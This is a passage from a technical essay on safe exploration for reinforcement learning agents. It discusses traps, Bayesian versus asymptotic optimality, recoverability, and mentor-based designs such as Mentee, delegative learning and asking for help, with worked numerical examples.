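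Numbers make the objection clearer. Say that life without the experiment has value 0.5, and that confirming P2 would raise this to 0.51. A Bayesian agent then runs the experiment only if

$$0.51\,(1-p) > 0.5,$$

where $p$ is its belief in P1, so $p$ must be below about 2%. A rule that runs the experiment with probability one in a million at each step ignores $p$ altogether. Within a million steps it has a 63% chance of running it, whether P1 has a probability of 1% or 99%. If the opportunity lasts, the agent almost certainly runs the experiment in the end.

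The exploration rate could instead fall so quickly that the agent might never run the experiment. It might then never correct a mistaken fear, and the two-world bound applies to the remaining total probability that it runs the experiment. If a minimum rate guarantees recovery from a mistaken fear, the agent is also certain to fall into the trap when the trap is real.

The first participant answered that changing the exploration rate and changing the prior are equivalent in theory. He thought it might be easier to find a rate that works for ordinary priors than to be sure that ordinary priors lead to good rates. Others objected that standard AIXI is deterministic, while the usual exploration rules are random. They added that a prior can make an agent explore more after one set of inputs and less after another, which a single exploration rate cannot do. The first participant then granted that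 the two would differ in practice, but still thought that people would find a rate easier to understand.

The discussion also gave an example of a mistaken hope, in which an agent's prior might give a large weight to an environment that is indistinguishable from our universe, except that many good things happen if someone blows up the sun. No amount of safe training would remove this belief. A Bayesian agent with a reasonable prior gives this environment negligible weight and does not blow up the sun. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually do so if it has a recurring, recognisable means, because the proof of the Try Everything lemma uses hypotheses of exactly this kind.

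The objection to a universal minimum rate is therefore sound, but it does not justify AIXI under every universal prior, because it assumes that a correct prior exists and that the agent has it. If the prior is based on program length, the odds it assigns to P1 may depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. In that case, the agent's caution is no better justified than a forced experiment.

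### Why not simply recommend Bayes-optimality

Cohen faced the same question when he presented the paper on LessWrong in *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*. He thought that exploration is not safe and that an agent should leave it to a person or another trusted entity. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime contributor to the forum, quoted the passage that calls AIXI's behaviour reasonable. He asked why the paper concluded that artificial agents need something like parenting, instead of recommending Bayesian optimality over asymptotic optimality.

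Cohen replied that the simplest form of parenting would already include a Bayes-optimal agent. But little can be said about how much such an agent will explore or learn, since almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. Any agent must trade learning against safety. Cohen thinks a Bayes-optimal agent handles this trade-off less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but that nothing shows it does so correctly. If trusted people can guide the agent towards situations where the trade-off is less severe, designers might as well let them.

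Another reader suggested that the problem arises only because the theory requires success in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow, whereas people know the laws will not change and so can do well without exhaustive exploration. Cohen answered that people are only *pretty sure* of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty they must still either give up knowledge, and perhaps better policies, or risk destruction. His example of choosing safety was slowing down some areas of science because of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some discovery might devastate civilisation by default.

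The reader's point does count somewhat against the theorems. The Try Everything lemma requires an agent to take seriously the possibility of a heaven after the thousandth failed attempt, so the proof doesn't apply to someone who excludes such hypotheses. The two-world bound is harder to avoid because it requires only one action whose effects are unknown and possibly permanent. The physics experiment is an example, and it involves no change in the laws of nature.

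Rohin Shah, who wrote about the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that an agent cannot explore without any violations unless it has a mentor who already knows how to avoid them. But he argued in a comment on Cohen's post that more limited exploration can be safe. Once an agent has a good model of the world, it can explore where it is uncertain about the outcome but confident that nothing permanently bad will happen. He does this with food when he doesn't know whether he will like a dish but is quite confident that it won't poison him.

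This rule is sensible for most everyday learning. But like any test that the agent considers reversible, it does not help an agent that fears the lever itself, because that agent lacks the confidence the rule requires.

A commenter also asked whether any guarantee could be weaker than asymptotic optimality and still useful, without turning into expected utility maximisation. The commenter noted that requiring a strategy to do well on average over some distribution of environments leads back to a Bayesian agent with that distribution as its prior. One proposal was to compare the agent only with strategies too simple to contain the best answer, for example by allowing 100 symbols when the best policy needs 1,000. This did not satisfy the commenter, because even a small class of strategies may include one that picks the best action by luck. In the two-lever example, "pull" and "stay" are both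 short policies, so a limit on length would exclude neither. Cohen replied that he did not think there was a good answer, and could suggest only the paper's guarantee for Mentee, an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

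## Assumptions under which recovery can be guaranteed

No policy can keep its losses small in both the harmless world and the trap world, because a single pull may do permanent harm. An assumption that rules out permanent harm removes this obstacle. It can restrict the agent's beliefs, so that no hypothesis contains a trap, or only the true environment, in which case the agent may still be 99% sure of a trap and has to overcome that fear.

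### Beliefs that contain no traps

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter calls a policy *self-optimizing* if its average reward per step approaches the best possible in every environment of a class as its lifetime grows. He proved that if any policy achieves this in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy does too, whatever positive weights the prior assigns to the environments.

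The proof rests on a short inequality. Suppose some policy falls short of the optimal value by $\Delta_\nu$ in each environment $\nu$. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ does at least as well on average over the prior, so its average shortfall is at most $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\Delta_\nu$. Its shortfall in the true environment $\mu$, multiplied by $w(\mu)$, is only one part of that average. Hence

$$V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu \;\le\; \frac{1}{w(\mu)} \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu .$$

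If the other policy's shortfall goes to zero in every environment in the class, so does the right-hand side, however small $w(\mu)$ is. A bad prior can therefore only delay success in such a class.

Hutter's main application is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. In an ergodic process the agent can always return to earlier states, so no environment in the class has a trap. Hutter (2005, Theorem 5.38) proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if the effective horizon grows without limit.

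Leike's explanation is that a fixed number of steps is enough to explore any of these environments fully, to a chosen level of confidence. At any time, the agent could therefore forget its whole history, explore from scratch and then exploit what it found. As the horizon grows, the share of the remaining weight taken up by exploration shrinks towards zero, so this plan loses almost nothing in any environment of the class. Applying the inequality to the agent's current beliefs shows that the Bayes-optimal policy also loses almost nothing.

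In an ergodic process the plan works after any history, including a timid agent's own. Leike notes that the general theorem behind this result has confused many readers because Hutter's statement of it was not explicit about which policy produces the history. If the plan worked only after a thorough explorer's history, the theorem would show that a Bayesian agent acts well when it inherits such a history, but not that a timid agent ever produces one.

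The guarantee also requires the horizon to grow. Leike points out that with a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can prevent recovery even when every hypothesis is ergodic. The theorem also covers only agents whose mixture contains only ergodic processes. It does not apply to AIXI, even in an ergodic world, because AIXI's universal prior still includes the matched trap hypotheses.

### What patience can overcome

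Suppose that the feared penalty in the two-lever example is a setback and not hell. A pull of the untried lever either gives 0.9 per step, as before, or gives nothing for 1,000 steps, after which the agent can return to the safe lever. The agent is 99% sure of the setback, does not discount and has $H$ steps to live. Pulling is then better than staying if

$$0.01 \cdot 0.9H + 0.99 \cdot 0.5\,(H - 1{,}000) > 0.5H ,$$

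which holds once $H$ exceeds 123,750 steps. If the penalty is permanent, the second term disappears and the condition becomes $0.009H > 0.5H$. The lifetime cancels, so no horizon is long enough.

| Belief in the penalty | Horizon needed if it lasts 1,000 steps | Value of a pull if it is permanent (safe lever: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11,250 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 123,750 | 0.009 |
| 99.9% | 1.25 million | 0.0009 |
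| 99.9999% | 1.25 billion | 0.0000009 |

Hutter's inequality gives the same threshold. The policy "pull once, then keep to the better lever" loses nothing in the harmless world and 500 units in the setback world. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore loses at most $0.99 \cdot 500/0.01 = 49{,}500$ units in the harmless world, or $49{,}500/H$ per step. An agent that never pulled would lose 0.4 units per step in that world, which exceeds this limit when $H$ is above 123,750.

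Under geometric discounting, the agent pulls only if its discount factor is above about 0.999992. At 0.9999, a pull has a value of only 0.457, and because the horizon never changes, the agent still refuses to pull after a billion steps. At 0.99, a setback of 1,000 steps is practically indistinguishable from hell.

With power discounting, $\gamma_k = k^{-2}$, the horizon grows and the agent recovers. Pulling is better than never pulling from about step 123,000 on, but the agent waits until about step 246,000 because the same setback takes up a smaller share of the remaining weight the later it comes.

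All of this requires the agent to be nearly certain that the penalty would end. Suppose it still assigns 1% probability to the lever being harmless, but divides the other 99% between the setback and hell. If hell has probability $q$, a very patient agent values a pull at $0.009 + 0.5(0.99 - q)$, which exceeds 0.5 only if $q$ is below 0.8%. Even a small belief that the penalty is permanent therefore undoes the effect of patience, and a universal prior always gives that possibility some weight.

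### Episodes and resets

Many learning problems come in episodes, as video games do, and a reset turns hell into a setback that ends with the episode.

Suppose the levers reset every 100 steps and the agent is again 99% sure of a trap. If it pulls at the start of an episode and the trap is real, it loses 50 units, so the risk is worth taking only if the agent has at least 124 episodes left. But it can wait until the last step of an episode, when it would lose only half a unit to a real trap. With two more episodes to come, the expected gain from pulling then is $0.01 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 201 \approx 0.80$ units and the expected loss is $0.99 \cdot 0.5 \approx 0.50$. The agent therefore pulls, although it would never do so without resets.

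However, the agent has to believe that each episode starts afresh. A universal agent also considers the hypothesis that pulling the feared lever leads to a hell that continues through every later episode. Earlier resets are not evidence against this hypothesis, because none of them followed a pull of that lever. If the agent assigns it a probability above 0.8%, it stays with the safe lever no matter how many episodes remain. Episodes therefore help much more when the designer builds the reset into the agent's beliefs than when the world merely happens to have one.

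### Recoverable environments

Leike's recoverability assumption leaves the agent's beliefs alone and restricts only the true environment $\mu$. It requires that

$$\sup_{\pi} \left| \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty .$$

The formula compares two agents that both act optimally from step $t$ on. One has also acted optimally until then, and the other has followed the worst possible policy $\pi$. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their prospects goes to zero as $t$ grows.

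The harmless two-lever world is recoverable under any discounting, because 0.9 is always available whatever the agent did before. The trap world is not recoverable, because an agent that has pulled is 0.5 behind forever. In the setback world, recoverability depends on the discount function. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, an agent that has just pulled loses almost the full 0.5, however late it pulls, so the environment is not recoverable. With $\gamma_k = k^{-2}$, the loss is about 0.005 at step 100,000 and keeps falling. Leike therefore treats recovery as partly an effect of the horizon. If the horizon grows, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent observes it only in part. *Weakly communicating* means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good.

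Leike's theorem connects this assumption with regret, which counts every loss from the start. If $\mu$ is recoverable and a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean there, its regret is sublinear. The discount function must meet three conditions:

- Every step has positive weight. An agent could otherwise do great damage at steps that count for nothing.
- The weights never increase. If they oscillated, the agent could schedule its costly actions for the steps with low weight.
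- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If it grew in proportion, the agent could spend a constant fraction of its life exploring.

Power discounting fails the last condition. Geometric discounting meets all three but makes recoverability hard to satisfy, as the setback example shows. Leike suggests a compromise, $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, under which the horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and 9,200 at step one million. With these weights, a Bayes-optimal agent that is 99% sure the lever causes a 1,000-step setback would not test it until about 3.8 billion steps had passed.

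The proof combines two facts. Asymptotic optimality makes the agent nearly as good as possible from where it stands, and recoverability makes where it stands nearly as good as anywhere it could have been. From some step $t_0$ on, its discounted future is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of any rival's. Leike then converts this into a bound on undiscounted reward. In a slightly simplified form, the average regret per step over the first $m$ steps is at most

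$$\varepsilon + \frac{t_0 + c\,H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}, \qquad \text{where } c = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a discount factor of 0.99 and $t_0 = 10{,}000$, the regret over a million steps is at most about 0.02 per step. The theorem does not give a value for $t_0$, so it gives no rate.

Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time, is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment of its class, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable one. This holds even if the agent mostly believes in traps, since only the true environment has to be recoverable. In the harmless world, the Thompson sampler that is 99% sure of a trap takes about 45,000 steps to pull and loses 18,000 units before then. That loss averages 0.018 per step over a million steps and less over longer periods. AIXI with the same belief loses 0.4 on every step,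 and recoverability doesn't prevent this because AIXI never becomes asymptotically optimal.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have linear regret. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.9, and another gives a reward of 1 for 300 steps, followed by hell, where the reward is 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second lever has a normalized value of 0.951, compared with 0.9 for the first. The optimal discounted policy therefore chooses the second lever and, after the 300 steps, loses 0.9 per step forever.

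Learning can still be very slow in a recoverable world. Leike cites a regret bound by Peter Auer and colleagues for ergodic Markov decision processes, of about $dS\sqrt{Am}$ after $m$ steps. $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $d$ the *diameter*, the number of steps an agent needs on average to get from one state to another. In the setback world, $d$ and $S$ are both around 1,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is below $m$, the most an agent could lose, only after about 2 trillion steps. An agent with just two hypotheses needs one pull, but the bound has to cover every process of that size.

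Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on a general theory of intelligent agents, gives an example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) where learning is slow even though mistakes do little harm. The agent has to enter a password, and a wrong entry only sends it back to the beginning. The environment's description length in bits and its diameter are both roughly the length of the password. But for a 30-bit password, the agent needs hundreds of millions of attempts on average, because each failed attempt rules out only one password.

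### Why priors with traps are usually unlearnable

Kosoy judges an agent by its *Bayesian regret*, which is its shortfall averaged over its own prior:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi,\gamma) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\left(V^*_\nu - V^\pi_\nu\right),$$

where the values are those at the start, with discount factor $\gamma$. A prior is *learnable* if some choice of policy for each $\gamma$ makes this quantity vanish as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Asymptotic optimality lets the agent's age go to infinity and forgives everything lost on the way. Kosoy lets the agent become more patient instead and counts every loss from the first step.

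She claims that a prior containing traps is in general unlearnable. In the two-lever example, if the agent assigns probability 4/9 to the trap, every policy has a Bayesian regret of at least 2/9, however patient the agent is. But a prior that assigns 99% to the 1,000-step setback is learnable, because pulling at once has Bayesian regret $0.495(1-\gamma^{1000})$, which is about 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.99999$ and goes to zero as patience increases.

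Some priors with real traps are learnable too. If faulty wiring is the only possible trap, and would make a lamp turn red half the time, a patient agent can watch twenty lamps before risking the trap. The chance of missing the fault is then under one in a million, and watching longer can make it arbitrarily small. The delay loses almost no value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The prior becomes unlearnable if it also includes a matched trap hypothesis, under which the lamp stays green.

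The verdict also depends on how a prior's probability is divided into hypotheses, as Kosoy concedes. Suppose one button leads to heaven and another to hell. If the agent has two equally probable hypotheses about which is which, its Bayesian regret is 1/2 whichever button it presses. If it has a single hypothesis in which a fair coin decides, its regret is zero, because no policy could have done better in that environment. The agent expects the same percepts and acts the same way in both cases, but under Bayesian regret its uncertainty counts as a failure to learn only when it is between hypotheses.

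Kosoy argues that if no algorithm can make the regret vanish, the only obvious natural requirement left is to come close to Bayes-optimality, which is possible in principle under any prior but can be computationally hard. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that in the known cases where an algorithm approaches Bayes-optimality in reasonable time, the environments contain no irreversible transitions. When traps are allowed, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard with only a few deterministic hypotheses, so an efficient method for all cases almost certainly doesn't exist.

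Bayes-optimality also does not guarantee recovery, since an agent that is 99% sure of the trap is Bayes-optimal when it never pulls. Kosoy calls this problem *Bayesian paranoia*. An agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm leads to hell will never lift it to find out. She suspects that rationality includes some optimism, and notes that early experimenters with electricity and chemistry could not have shown from their theories that their experiments wouldn't destroy the world. In a discussion of her ideas, another researcher preferred to keep a fixed prior, as AIXI does, and work on finding a good one, which leaves the agent's recovery dependent on the prior.

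### Guarantees that Kosoy has proposed

Kosoy has suggested several weaker guarantees for agents that face traps. They are research proposals with more or less precise conditions, not theorems like Hutter's and Leike's.

In the *expanding safety envelope*, every hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true. The agent chooses at random among the actions that are on the lists of all its remaining hypotheses. As it learns, it rules out some hypotheses, which may make more actions available. Kosoy argues that an algorithm could efficiently check whether this process will discover enough safe actions, but leaves open what regret bounds would follow. In the lamp example, green lamps would discredit the bad-wiring hypothesis and make the untried lever available. If the prior included a matched trap hypothesis, the lever would never become available.

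Another proposal is an *opportunistic* guarantee for an agent whose prior is too complicated to plan with. The agent can compute what its prior predicts after any history, and it uses these simulations to look for a simpler description of its current beliefs, such as one in which certain actions are known to be safe. Whenever its beliefs support a useful description of this kind, the agent should exploit it, and the guarantee would be that it performs well from then on. The guarantee would not cover an agent whose beliefs never support such a description, such as one with odds of 2 to 1 on a matched trap.

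Kosoy has also considered changing the prior itself, by giving less weight to environments in which the agent would do badly:

$$w'(\nu) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\, e^{-\beta R(\nu)} .$$

Here $R(\nu)$ is the shortfall in $\nu$ of the policy that is optimal under the new weights $w'$, so the weights and the policy must be consistent with each other, and $\beta$ sets the degree of optimism. This reweighting does not always cure a fear of traps. The two-lever example has two solutions when the agent starts 99% sure of the trap, $\beta = 10$, and the small random errors that she also builds into the policy are left out. In one, the agent becomes 40% sure of the trap and pulls. In the other, it stays. Staying would be a mistake only in the harmless world, so the formula reduces that world's weight and the agent ends up 99.98% sure of the trap.

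Kosoy's most ambitious proposal assumes that the world can be explored in stages by a sequence of learners $A_0, A_1, A_2, \dots$, each more powerful than the one before and each making the next stage reasonably safe. The weakest learner falls into traps at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$ per step and runs for $T_0$ steps, with $\varepsilon_0 T_0$ much smaller than 1. For instance, at a rate of one in a million per step over 10,000 steps, the chance of disaster is about 1%. The next learner starts with everything the first one observed, which keeps its own rate of falling into traps low, and so on up the sequence. Kosoy models this on evolution, followed by human culture, followed by individual people.

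The other researcher doubted that our world is like this, because most species have gone extinct, and people have avoided nuclear war by reasoning about it, since nobody could safely learn by trying. Kosoy replied that she wanted to formalise this reasoning from earlier knowledge by finding the conditions under which a learner knows enough about a trap before reaching it. But she granted that such an assumption concerns the prior as a whole and not single environments, and that it might amount to little more than assuming the prior is learnable. Any learnable class trivially satisfies a version of it if the successful learning algorithm itself serves as $A_0$. Giving the assumption content would require limiting the first learner, perhaps in its computing power, and she has not settled on a limit.

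## Learning about traps from a mentor or operator

A mentor is a trusted outside party who can choose actions in the agent's place. If a mentor pulls a lever that the agent fears, the agent can learn what the lever does without first having to judge the pull worthwhile. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the lever is a trap, and the mentor's pull is followed by a reward of 0.9. The reward refutes the trap hypothesis just as it would if the agent had pulled the lever itself, because Bayes' rule uses only the actions and percepts in the history, not who chose the actions.

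If the trap is real, the agent ends up in hell whether it or the mentor pulls the lever. A mentor therefore helps only by knowing something about the lever that the agent doesn't, or by taking a risk that the agent refuses.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. In the same paper, they proposed an alternative called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. The mentor must be trustworthy but need not be close to optimal.

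Mentee starts with a prior over environments, as AIXI does, and a second prior over the policies the mentor might be following. It updates the prior over policies only on steps where the mentor acts. Both priors must have finite entropy, and they must give positive weight to the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, respectively.

At each step Mentee hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ be the information about the environment and the mentor's policy that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. Mentee turns each of these amounts into a number between 0 and 1,

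$$q_{m,k} = \min\Big(\frac{\eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}}{m},\; 1\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets how inquisitive the agent is. It then averages these numbers for each length $m$, and the probability of deferring is a weighted sum of the averages:

$$d(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{m(m+1)} \cdot \frac{q_{m,0} + q_{m,1} + \dots + q_{m,m-1}}{m}.$$

Terms that refer to times before the agent's first step count as 0. The weights $\frac{1}{m(m+1)}$ sum to 1, so $d$ is at most 1. When Mentee doesn't defer, it acts as AIXI would.

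Mentee's formula closely resembles Inq's, but Inq looks for the most informative plan available, whereas Mentee considers only what it would learn from the mentor's likely behaviour. A highly informative but deadly experiment therefore attracts Inq, but doesn't attract Mentee unless Mentee thinks the mentor would carry it out.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) had used a simpler rule for an episodic agent. The mentor takes over a whole episode with probability $\min\{1, \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$, where IG is the information the agent expects to gain from that episode. As with BayesExp's exploration phases, deferral must fade because the prior's finite entropy limits how much the agent can learn. Mentee has no episodes to mark where a demonstration begins and ends, so its formula sums over demonstrations of every length, including ones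 that could already be under way.

If Mentee's effective horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting, two results hold with probability 1. The probability of deferring goes to zero, and

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\;\Big(V^{\text{Mentee}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big) \ge 0 ,$$

so Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Once Mentee expects to learn almost nothing from the mentor, its forecasts for the mentor's policy are nearly right. By on-policy convergence, so are its forecasts for its own. If it kept earning less than the mentor could, it would see that the mentor's policy was better and would switch.

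Mentee can recover even if the mentor rarely pulls the untried lever. Suppose the trap doesn't exist, Mentee is 99% sure that it does, and Mentee already knows that the mentor pulls the lever on 1% of the steps the mentor controls. One step of mentoring then has an expected information gain of $0.01 \cdot 0.081 \approx 0.0008$ bits. With $\eta = 1$, the one-step term alone gives a deferral probability of 0.0004, so the mentor first pulls the lever after at most about 250,000 steps on average. From then on, Mentee always pulls the lever and earns 0.9 per step, compared with 0.504 for the mentor's policy.

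Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the main gap in this design, which is that only the exploration is safe. Mentee can still destroy itself while it maximises reward. If the lever is a trap but Mentee gives this only a 10% probability, it values a pull at 0.81 and pulls the lever at the first step it controls. Watching the mentor avoid the lever for 1,000 steps wouldn't help, because Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent. It learns from the results of the mentor's actions but infers nothing from the actions the mentor avoids. The second result still holds for a Mentee in hell, because the mentor's policy would also earn 0 from there.

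### A maze with a guide

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the trapped 10-by-10 mazes where Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq had explored until they fell into traps. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. The reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. Mentee assumed that on each square the mentor picked at random from some set of permitted directions. Four directions allow 15 such sets per square, so the 100 squares gave $15^{100}$ possible policies, which Mentee initially treated as equally likely. The agents planned six steps ahead and simulated 1,200 futures for each decision. Mentee used $\eta = 0.1$.

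Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the three explorers and more than its mentor. It deferred on 6.7% (± 2.5 percentage points) of its steps. Its prior over the mentor's policies had an entropy of about 391 bits, which helps explain why deferral faded slowly. The mentor also sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser it had already found, and the planning algorithm was slow to bring Mentee back.

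The experiment also involved mistaken fears, although the paper doesn't present it that way. Mentee initially assigned a 25% probability to a trap on each square, and a trap took away 30 units of reward at every step. Entering an unknown square therefore had an expected loss of at least 7.5 units, while six steps at a dispenser would yield 4.5 on average. A planner that calculated this correctly would never have entered an unknown square, although 80% of the squares had no trap. A mentor with the same fears would have stayed in the corner, but this one knew which squares were harmless and walked across them, which removed Mentee's fears one square at a time.

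### Delegating to a sane adviser

Mentee's guarantee ignores past losses. The guarantee in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) counts every loss from the first step but needs stronger assumptions. The environment is one of $N$ Markov decision processes with finitely many states and known rewards. At each step, the agent acts directly or delegates to an adviser. After delegating, it sees the adviser's action and the new state. Each of the $N$ hypotheses describes both the environment and the adviser's policy, and all start with equal probability.

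Under every hypothesis the adviser must be *$\varepsilon$-sane*, which means that in every state:

- the adviser never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and
- the adviser takes some action that is optimal in the long run with probability above $\varepsilon$.

The algorithm is a cautious form of Thompson sampling. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis and follows the optimal policy for it. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. It takes an action itself only if every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser a positive chance of taking that action in that state. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser.

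This check keeps the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, because an action that a sane adviser might take is not a trap. Cohen and colleagues summarise the rule as taking an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. The algorithm is slightly more permissive, since the agent can take an action without a demonstration if the adviser might take it under all the agent's hypotheses.

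In the two-lever example, equal starting probabilities give the trap a probability of 50%. This is above the 4/9 threshold, so AIXI would never pull the untried lever. Suppose the adviser would pull it on 10% of delegated steps if it is harmless and never if it is a trap. When the delegating agent draws the harmless hypothesis, its best action is to pull, but it delegates because a sane adviser would never pull under the trap hypothesis. If the lever is harmless, the adviser takes ten delegated steps on average to pull it. That pull refutes the trap hypothesis before any reward arrives.

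Each delegated step in which the adviser does not pull the lever also counts as evidence, multiplying the odds of the harmless hypothesis by 0.9. With $\eta = 0.01$, the agent drops that hypothesis after 44 such steps and uses only the safe lever from then on. If the other lever is harmless, there is about a 1% chance that the adviser happens not to pull it in 44 steps and the agent draws the wrong conclusion.

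In the earlier two-lever example, the larger of a policy's losses in the harmless world and the trap world was at least 2/9. That limit assumed that the agent saw the same percepts in both worlds until the first pull. A sane adviser breaks this assumption by behaving differently in the two worlds before the agent pulls anything. To do so, the adviser must already know, or be able to tell, which world it is in.

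With suitable settings, Kosoy proves that in each of the $N$ environments the regret is below $C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, where $C$ is a constant and

$$\Xi = \left(N^6\, \ln N\, \Big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + |\mathcal{A}|\Big)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar{t}$ measures how much harm recoverable mistakes do. The number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $1-\gamma$ shrinks by a factor of 16, the regret bound halves and the number of delegations roughly doubles. The number of delegations is limited because each one yields information at least proportional to $\eta\varepsilon$, and the agent has only $\ln N$ to gain in total.

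The bound weakens quickly as hypotheses are added. If we ignore $C$ and $\bar{t}$ and assume two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound for two hypotheses drops below 1, the largest possible regret, only when $1-\gamma$ is below about 1 in 4,500. For ten hypotheses, $1-\gamma$ has to be below about 1 in 235 million. The theorem doesn't cover a universal class, which has infinitely many hypotheses.

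| | Mentee | Delegative reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | All computable ones | A finite list of processes with finitely many states |
| Requirement on the mentor | A policy in the agent's class; trustworthy if exploration is to be safe | Never enters traps, sometimes acts optimally |
| Performance reached | At least the mentor's | Close to optimal |
| Losses counted | Only from the current position onwards | From the first step |
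| Speed of learning | No bound | Explicit bound |

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent in a world with finitely many states can eventually ask for advice in every one. In a larger world, the same situation rarely occurs twice, so the agent must decide when advice from one situation applies to another. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces Bayesian hypotheses with an assumption about similarity between situations. Its agent faces a sequence of $T$ inputs and either acts or asks the mentor on each one. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. The agent aims to make its chance of surviving all $T$ steps nearly as high as the mentor's.

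The assumption, called *local generalization*, is that when an agent faces input $x$ and copies what the mentor did for input $x'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. A universal class contains environments in which an action is harmless in one situation and fatal in another that looks almost identical. Local generalization rules out such environments for actions copied from the mentor.

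Similarity alone doesn't protect an agent that rarely asks for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, then in the worst case its chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Their construction divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, $L = 1$ and 1,000 questions to the mentor, a wrong action carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe. But the agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and there it can only guess. It makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

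The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online prediction. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. If that input is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the risk of each one. For inputs described by $n$ numbers, the agent's chance of survival over $T$ steps is lower than the mentor's by order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithms and constants. Both the gap in survival chance and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks therefore go to zero as $T$ grows.

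That paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward under these conditions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) showed that it can in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and no resets. They compare the rewards of the agent and the mentor when each follows its own path from the same starting state, so entering hell adds to the agent's regret at every later step. The average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

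This can take extremely long in a world with many dimensions. Up to constants, both quantities shrink like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. After a billion steps, this factor is about 0.6% for $n = 1$ but 39% for $n = 10$. Plaut and colleagues point out that this kind of dependence on dimension is typical of online learning that relies on distances between states.

### Keeping the fear on purpose

All these designs use a mentor to teach the agent what it may safely do. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also use a mentor, but they deliberately make their agent afraid. They start from the problem that Mentee leaves open, where an agent wrongly believes an action is safe and destroys itself or something else by taking it.

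The agent ranks environments by their current probability and takes them from the top until they hold more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the highest value in the worst environment of that set:

$$\pi^{\beta}_t \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) .$$

In the two-lever example with $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent avoids the untried lever whenever its belief in the trap is 5% or more, while AIXI's threshold is 4/9. Suppose safe observations have ruled out everything except the truth and a matched trap hypothesis with odds of 0.1. AIXI values a pull at 0.82 and pulls. The pessimistic agent never pulls on its own initiative, because its belief in the trap is 9% and no safe observation will lower it.

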